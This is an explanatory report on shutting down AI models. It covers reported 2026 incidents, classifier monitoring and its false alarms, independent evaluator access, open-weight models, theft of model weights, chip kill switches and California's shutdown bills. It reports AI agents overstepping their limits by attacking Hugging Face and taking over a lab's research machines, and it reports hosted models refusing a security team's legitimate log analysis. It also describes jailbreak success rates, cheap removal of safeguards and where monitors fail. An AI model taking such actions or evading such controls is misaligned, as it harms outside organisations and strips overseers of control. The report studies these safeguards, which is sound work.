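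Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that all of these were internal tests and none involved a customer's agent. In the same article, Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed the Fable jailbreak, asked what chance other organisations have of containing agents if the leading developers cannot. The comparison is not quite fair, because the import firm does not tell its agent to hack anything and the provider's safeguards stay on. But the firm also has no security team, and two of Anthropic's three victims show how easily an organisation can overlook such an intruder.

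### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its own tests, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on contractors. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent review. Meta promised a full account once its investigation was complete. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked who may authorise weaker safeguards during a test, a question that applies to all three companies.

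OpenAI made the largest changes, although it told reporters that they were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also separated its sandboxes more strictly from the internet and from one another, so an agent that gets past one barrier still faces others. Automated monitors must now follow the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI expects the new measures to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training.

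OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most important change may be that, for the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and are expected to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. On June 27, the staff on call correctly traced the alert to the test but let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it if the alert had been classed as severe.

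## Monitoring what models and users do

OpenAI's new rule for pausing a suspicious test takes effect only after something raises an alert. Any off switch has the same limitation, because whoever controls it must first learn that a model is doing harm and work out which accounts or copies are involved. They must later judge when it is safe to turn the model back on. Developers can learn this through monitoring, the automated or human review of a model's inputs, outputs and actions. In both of the summer's incidents, however, outsiders raised the alarm. Amazon's researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did.

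### How Anthropic screens Fable 5

Anthropic monitors Fable 5 both during conversations and afterwards. During a conversation, safety classifiers check what the user asks and what the model produces. They look for cybersecurity content, biology and chemistry content, and attempts to extract the model's abilities for a rival system (Cabili, 2026, *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model*). When a classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Classifiers like these would probably not stop someone from using Fable to forge the import firm's invoices, because a request to draft an invoice looks like ordinary office work.

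Dangerous requests can also look routine in the areas that the classifiers do cover. A programmer who asks for the flaws in a piece of code may want to repair them or exploit them. Anthropic therefore blocks ambiguous requests along with plainly harmful ones. It also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate some users.

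The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get a model to do one specific thing it would otherwise refuse to do, and with a wide margin that thing may well be harmless. Anthropic classifies every Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June as this minor kind. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks something harmful is more serious, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, is the most serious. Cabili reports that participants in a reward scheme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak before the release and found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

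At launch, Opus 4.8 stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, and it counts a long session once however many requests the classifiers stopped, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic product manager conceded that the company might block some harmless requests at first. The classifier that Anthropic added in June made false alarms more common, but the company did not say by how much.

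That classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Nobody can say what share of all harmful requests the classifiers catch, because misses that nobody notices aren't counted.

Anthropic therefore also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. It keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, even for business customers who had negotiated that it would store nothing. According to Cabili, the company wants the records to spot new kinds of attack and reduce its classifiers' errors.

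### A hypothetical million requests

Suppose users send a model one million requests, ten of them harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and do not describe Fable.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | About 10 | About 0 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | About 10,000 | About 990,000 | 999,990 |

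Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, because harmless requests are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the ten harmful ones. Someone who heard that the classifier was "99% accurate" might have expected nearly every flag to be correct.

A classifier that caught all ten would hardly change this ratio. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would help far more, since one flag in a hundred would then be correct. A wide safety margin makes the ratio worse, because it reduces missed cases by allowing more false alarms.

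One person spending two minutes on each of the 10,000 flags would need more than eight working weeks to check them all. By then the ten harmful requests would be weeks old, and a reviewer who had dismissed several hundred harmless requests might dismiss a harmful one too. A service with hundreds of millions of users also receives far more than a million requests.

A system that automatically closed an account at every flag would act on roughly a thousand innocent requests for each guilty one. If it instead withdrew the model from everyone at every flag, it would do so about once every hundred requests, almost always because of a false flag. An automatic response to a single flag therefore has to do little damage when the flag is wrong. Rerouting meets this standard because an innocent user still gets an answer from an older model. Closing an account or withdrawing a model requires better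 evidence than a single flag.

Counting flags by account can help reviewers find an attacker. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each. A harmless account would have one false alarm on average. If an attacker sent all ten harmful requests from one account, that account would have about eleven flags, and a harmless account would almost never get that many by chance. A reviewer could start with that account instead of reading 10,000 flags.

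In practice, some users trigger more false alarms than others. A security engineer who repairs code all day might trigger the classifier constantly and look just like an attacker. The attacker could also split the ten requests between ten accounts. Each account would then have about two flags, and about a quarter of the harmless accounts would have at least that many. To catch him, the provider would have to link the accounts by other evidence, such as a shared payment card or similar wording.

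### Where the monitors do not reach

Developers also need to monitor how their own staff and agents use their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring that examines records afterwards from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and code review. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Both distinctions matter for an off switch. If a monitor finds the next morning that an agent has damaged some files, staff can stop the agent and restore the files from a backup. But stopping an agent the next morning does not recover model weights it has already sent to a stranger, so something has to block the transfer beforehand.

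A classifier only helps where it is turned on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the same risk report. It reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Contractors are presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap is less alarming than 133 million chats might sound. But eleven months is a long time, and OpenAI's July test had a similar gap.

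### METR's review

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that rating for METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack.

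Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

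Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge that their review was relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

This is less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. An argument that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, and monitoring would have to improve to compensate. If monitoring missed a dangerous model, whoever holds the off switch would have no reason to use it.

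METR (2026) had already reached a similarly divided verdict in May, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report, on the risk of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of other evidence about the model that had appeared since the report, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

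### Assessors inside the companies

A reviewer who sees only a company's report cannot check whether the company's monitors work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is also not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and they depend partly on whether its monitors cover all of that use. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access, but the July attack, in which an unreleased prototype played the main part, supports its argument.

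Both companies have since given outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team of six received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto what the team publishes.

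In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations will publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged, which was to give outsiders the same access as employees. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

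| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, including any that OpenAI's monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
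| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The restriction on Transluce may matter most to the public. If its staff had been studying the July prototype under these terms, they could not have published what they found. Transluce's full findings will still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it is not taking payment for the work.

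The assessors can usually publish their conclusions, but not always the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

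Some researchers think this is too much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in a personal capacity that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same evidence. Anthropic replies that some of the information would be useful to criminals or competitors. The point about criminals is a good one for monitoring, because a description of what the monitors miss would also help people evade them. It is a weaker reason to withhold how often the monitors miss something, because an assessor could publish that rate without explaining how the misses happen.

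Access can also prove too narrow to support any firm conclusion. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits on Apollo's four-month project might leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo is allowed to say so publicly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

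### The privacy objection

Monitoring also means a company stores, and sometimes reads, what its customers write. A law firm or a hospital may have chosen Anthropic because the company had agreed to store nothing, and the 30-day rule overrode that agreement for its most capable models. Thieves can steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them. False alarms strengthen this privacy objection, because in the example of a million requests, a reviewer who read every flagged request would read about a thousand innocent ones for each harmful one.

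Anthropic can reply that it keeps the records for a limited time and has ruled out using them to train future models. Without the records, it could not connect ten suspicious requests that one person had spread over three weeks, or search for past attacks that its classifiers missed. The records also help it correct the classifiers, which should then flag fewer innocent people.

This is a convincing case for keeping some records, but a less convincing one for keeping everyone's. A provider could store only the flagged requests, about 10,000 out of the million in the example, but it could not then search the rest for missed attacks. It could also exempt customers whose identity and business it had checked, but outsiders reached a restricted Mythos model in April, which shows that criminals can get in through a trusted organisation. Either compromise would give up some security for some privacy.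 How much security would be lost depends on how often the stored records reveal an attack that the classifiers missed, which an assessor with access to the records could measure.

A customer who finds none of this acceptable can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider stores or reads anything. Criminals can do the same, and then the provider's classifiers and reviewers can't check their requests.

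## Model weights that cannot be recalled

Providers close accounts, withdraw models and screen requests on servers that they run or have arranged with a reseller, so these controls affect only people who have to use those servers. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model without sending the provider any requests it could block, and the provider may not know that the copy exists. Other people can get the weights when the provider publishes them, as developers of open-weight models do, or when someone steals them.

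### Five months from restricted to downloadable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Anthropic could restrict access because nobody else had the weights. Its post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

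By September the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Keeping Mythos Preview restricted therefore gave defenders roughly five months before anyone could download a similar model.

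Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, so it has an interest in that comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

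Someone who has the weights can also permanently remove the safeguards through further training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a congressional report estimates that this cost $4,400 for Zhipu's model and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The 95% presumably refers to plain requests, since the simple techniques in Anthropic's tests worked much more than 5% of the time.

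When Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. Zhipu could publish a safer GLM-5.3, but it could not make people replace the copies they already had.

### Chinese models in American companies

The congressional report came out on November 20, 2026. Its authors, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, with three companies as examples:

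- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

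The companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. CDO Magazine noted in mid-2026 that private companies may legally use them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use such models. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny.

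The chairs warn that removing these models could take years and cost taxpayers billions, as it did with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The chairs' evidence about AI suggests that replacement would be easier than this comparison implies. DoorDash estimated it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, and said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. But DoorDash's engineers know which models it runs. A small firm that bought a product with a renamed Chinese model inside may not know there is anything to replace, so removal across the economy could well take years.

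Huawei can interfere with its equipment through maintenance and updates, but Alibaba has no connection to the copies of its model on Airbnb's American servers, so it can neither read the guests' messages nor switch the copies off. A model's training can still affect its behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairs cite research finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

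The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The table adds a judgement of what each could do about copies people have already downloaded.

| Recommendation | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|
| Build an American open-weight alternative | Firms might replace Chinese copies with American ones, which nobody could recall either |
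| Set a standard for tracing models' origins, with an "AI bill of materials" | Firms could find copies inside products they have bought |
| Keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Organisations that obey the rule would remove their copies |
| Evaluate Chinese models systematically | Users would learn which copies are dangerous, usually after release |

These remedies mainly address dependence on China, and a criminal with a copy of GLM-5.3 could ignore all of them. The bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, would help most with shutdown. If investigators found a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model, each firm using it would have to stop its own copy, which it could do only if it knew it had one.

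In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology off their systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

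The harm the chairs worry about may have already begun. They write that attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attackers ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have cut them off.

### The case for open weights

Hugging Face's response to the July attack has become the best-known argument for open-weight models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the hosted models Claude Opus and Fable refused to analyse the attacker's activity. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the security team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

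In its disclosure, Hugging Face says a second benefit was that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company. The team did not know at the time that the attacking agents were OpenAI's. If it had sent the logs to one of OpenAI's hosted models, it would have unknowingly given its evidence to the company responsible for those agents.

Neither reason depends on the model being Chinese. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and there may have been no American one as good. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the ranking that the House chairs reviewed in the autumn, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

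David Sacks, the former White House adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Hugging Face disagreed, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its position is more convincing, because a provider could approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards only for them. But approved teams would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside company, so they would still have a reason to keep their own model. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) advises companies to set one up before they need it.

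Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the same abilities. He has a point, though his company depends on open models. But attackers get a new open model on the same day as defenders and can use it at once, while defenders must find the flaws, write fixes and persuade people to install them. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview gives defenders time to do some of this first.

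Open weights also protect users from losing access when a company withdraws a model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and promoted it as a model that customers could use across borders. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the order that depending on American AI is a risk. They report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. They wrote less than three weeks after the order, so most of that growth must have other causes, such as price.

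The House chairs report that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. American firms that already hold copies would be protected from that too, so for them a model that nobody can recall is a reliable one. The same reliability would appeal both to a hospital that lost a hosted model in June and to a criminal.

### How laboratories guard their weights

A developer that wants to keep control of its weights has to protect every machine that holds them, including the servers that run the model for users, research computers and any machines at cloud resellers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it. The main protections are encryption, limits on outgoing data and restrictions on staff.

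Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between data centres, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. But a processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, which exposes them in the memory of every server running the model. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's administrators. *AI Security Priorities* proposes stronger protection built into the hardware for places where this is not enough, such as national security work.

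The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in under 15 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying it would take more than eleven days, which would give monitors a fair chance of noticing the theft. One megabyte is hundreds of pages of text, so a server under that limit could answer its users normally. Anthropic announced a preliminary version of such limits in May 2025. These limits can't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and a patient thief might divide the weights among many machines.

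Insiders are harder to stop because their access is legitimate. A laboratory can let fewer people copy the weights, require a second person to approve each copy, and keep records that no single employee can erase. Each measure slows research, since researchers need the weights to study and improve the model.

AI models became a new kind of insider in the July incident, when OpenAI's agents took over some of the company's research machines without any employee's help. Laboratories now have to limit what their own models can access, as well as what their staff can. OpenAI took a step toward this when it encrypted the prototype after the attack.

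Keeping fewer copies makes theft harder but increases the danger of losing the model altogether. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig found a version of Jadepuffer, an AI ransomware agent, that specifically targets trained models on corporate networks. These models are expensive to train, and their owners may have no backup.

### What the laboratories claim

Most discussions of weight security still use a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. Irregular, whose chief executive helped to write the RAND report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory's weights, estimates which attackers could manage each one, and defines five security levels (SL).

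| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Many developers have since made promises about weight security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 companies, lists it as a common element. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Other developers have made no public commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

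Outsiders often have no way to check these promises. One developer wrote that its controls would make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the developer zero for measurable security thresholds because the promise contained no numbers.

Actual security in 2026 seems to be around the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would stop criminal gangs but not a determined state. This is a commentator's estimate, not an audit result. RAND has since described three ways to arrange proper checks: binding government standards, a federal programme that approves developers for government work, or an industry body that certifies them. A fourth option leaves companies to regulate themselves with more government help. California already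 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but this does not prove that the security works.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take longest to change. If the estimate of SL3 is right, the most capable states could probably steal a leading model today if they made it a priority.

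The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim may not notice that someone has copied a file, and has little reason to announce the theft if it does. In the April 2026 breach at Anthropic, outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. They could use the model, but nothing suggests that they took its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

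Competitors can also copy much of what a model does through distillation, without obtaining its weights. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that Chinese companies were systematically doing this to American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation produces a different, usually less capable model that the original developer cannot switch off. Someone could also steal the knowledge of how to train a model, which is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across an organisation, according to another RAND report.

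### Removing copies after a leak

Once weights are public, the quickest response is to ask hosting sites to delete them. Such requests work best in the first few hours. A site might also be able to use its records to identify who has already downloaded a copy. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model on a file-sharing network. Meta had offered them only to approved researchers. It sent takedown requests to websites, but the weights kept circulating because a file-sharing network has no central site to remove them from.

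A site that agrees to delete a model still has to recognise it. It can compare files' digital fingerprints automatically, but changing a single number in a file changes its fingerprint, and further training changes many. Even for Composer 2, a popular product from a legitimate company, an outside developer had to identify the underlying model.

Cloud companies can do more, because the largest models need more processors than most people own. If a cloud company learned that a customer was running a stolen model, it could close the account and cut off the processors within minutes. It would not normally know, because customers pay partly for privacy. It could check the identity of anyone renting a large number of processors, which would at least give investigators people to question.

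Such checks could reach some foreign users too. The House Select Committee on China argues that weaknesses in Chinese chipmaking leave the country's AI developers dependent on foreign cloud computing. But the users the United States would most want to stop are the least likely to rent processors from an American company. IANS reports that the chairs found a Chinese military project that planned to use four domestic developers' models on a network with no internet connection. No hosting site or cloud company could disable those copies.

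### A switch in the chip

Even if nobody can delete the weights, someone might still disable the processors that run them. In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, that its chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

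Reber's main objection was that a remote off switch is itself a vulnerability. Somebody has to hold a secret key that the chip accepts as authorization to shut down. An attacker who stole the key, or found a flaw in the mechanism, could disable every chip with the switch, including those in hospitals and banks. Owners cannot easily repair a hardware flaw. Foreign customers would also worry that the US government might use the switch in a trade dispute, and they would have more reason to worry after the June order to Anthropic.

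Supporters can reply that people already accept remote control of other devices, such as phones that their owners can lock after a theft. Reber answered that the owner chooses to use that feature and controls it. This distinction is fair, but it would not rule out every design. Engineers could limit the damage from one stolen key by requiring several organisations to approve a shutdown, or by giving each group of chips its own key. These precautions would make the switch safer but slower to use in an emergency.

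The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, was more modest. Its original text required exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, to make smuggling easier to detect. One method is to send the chip a message from a trusted server and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A stolen key would be less dangerous here because it might let a thief fake a chip's location but would not let anyone turn the chip off.

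Location checks can help keep chips from people who should not have them, but they do little about weights that are already outside their developer's control. A chip in an approved data centre in Ohio would pass the check while running a stolen model. A full off switch would have a similar limitation, because a processor has no built-in way to identify whose weights it is using. Officials would first have to find out which chips were running the stolen copy, and once they knew, they might be able to send the police or ask the data centre to unplug the chips instead.

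Tying the weights to particular chips would be more precise, but Barnett and colleagues graded this idea among the least ready. The developer would also have to do it before a theft, and it would not help with open-weight models, whose developers want them to run anywhere.

An off switch in American chips would affect only people who use them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the chip because it wanted them to buy from Chinese manufacturers, even though the H200 was better than the Chinese chips available to them. A mandatory off switch would give those laboratories another reason to buy Chinese chips.

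## From California's shutdown bill to the laws that passed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws covering the same kind of company, but these mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A European Union law does require a stop button, but only for certain products and not before December 2027.

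### What SB 1047 meant by a full shutdown

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, of a covered model controlled by a developer, and of all derivatives controlled by a developer. A covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million worth of computing power. Derivatives included exact copies, copies with some further training, and copies combined with other software.

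Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the means to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The bill also required it to publish the conditions for a shutdown, though it could redact trade secrets and other sensitive details. When shutting a model down, it had to consider whether this might disrupt critical infrastructure. The developer would have made the decision, and no official could have shut a model down directly, but California's attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a company that broke the rules.

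The bill would also have required data centre operators to check the identity of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down whatever that customer was using to train or run models. This might have caught a thief running stolen weights on rented processors. But running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a careful thief could have rented too little for the rule to apply.

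### How the duty became narrower

An earlier draft of the bill covered every copy of a model on machines held by the developer or by anyone operating a large computing cluster. It tried to exempt models released under open licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce called the wording "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The chamber argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing models openly. It thought the user who intended the harm should be liable.

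The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a June hearing, that the shutdown duty had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers. The committee rewrote the definition so that a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than in the model, and excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. It promised that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The June wording still listed "a covered model" without specifying whose, and the final bill limited this to a model the developer controlled.

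The rewrite addressed the objection about kill switches but not the one about liability. A developer still could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause mass casualties or similar harm. Developers of open-weight models therefore had to predict what strangers would do with them. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of versions that other people had trained further, since OpenAI had found that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour.

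Supporters argued that the bill required little. The committee estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power specified in the bill's definition, so the bill applied to none of them. The committee called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" and pointed out that developers already claimed to do them. It also quoted current and former employees of AI companies who had warned that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

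Even SB 1047's narrow shutdown duty would have had some effect. In July 2026, OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every version of its prototype. If the prototype was large enough for the bill to cover, OpenAI would have needed to have a way to stop all those versions promptly in place before training began. In practice, that means keeping an accurate list of where each copy is running.

### The veto

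Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He begins his argument in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

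He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

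The point about smaller models was a good one. In 2026 Anthropic found that its much weaker Haiku model could produce the same exploit that had helped get Fable 5 suspended. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left none covered in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) lists the ability to turn models off among the bill's main requirements, yet none of these objections was about shutdown. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the veto a missed opportunity that left everyone less safe.

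### From a duty to a disclosure

Newsom then set up a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener used them as the basis for SB 53, a new bill focused on transparency. In July the same Assembly committee strengthened it. One amendment would have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) stressed that developers would not be required to have that ability.

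Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the stronger version with no votes against. By early September, the bill had lost the shutdown disclosure and much else. Newsom signed the reduced bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto of the earlier bill.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
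|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | Nothing |
| Security of weights | Protections that suit the risk | Describe the protections | Describe the protections |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
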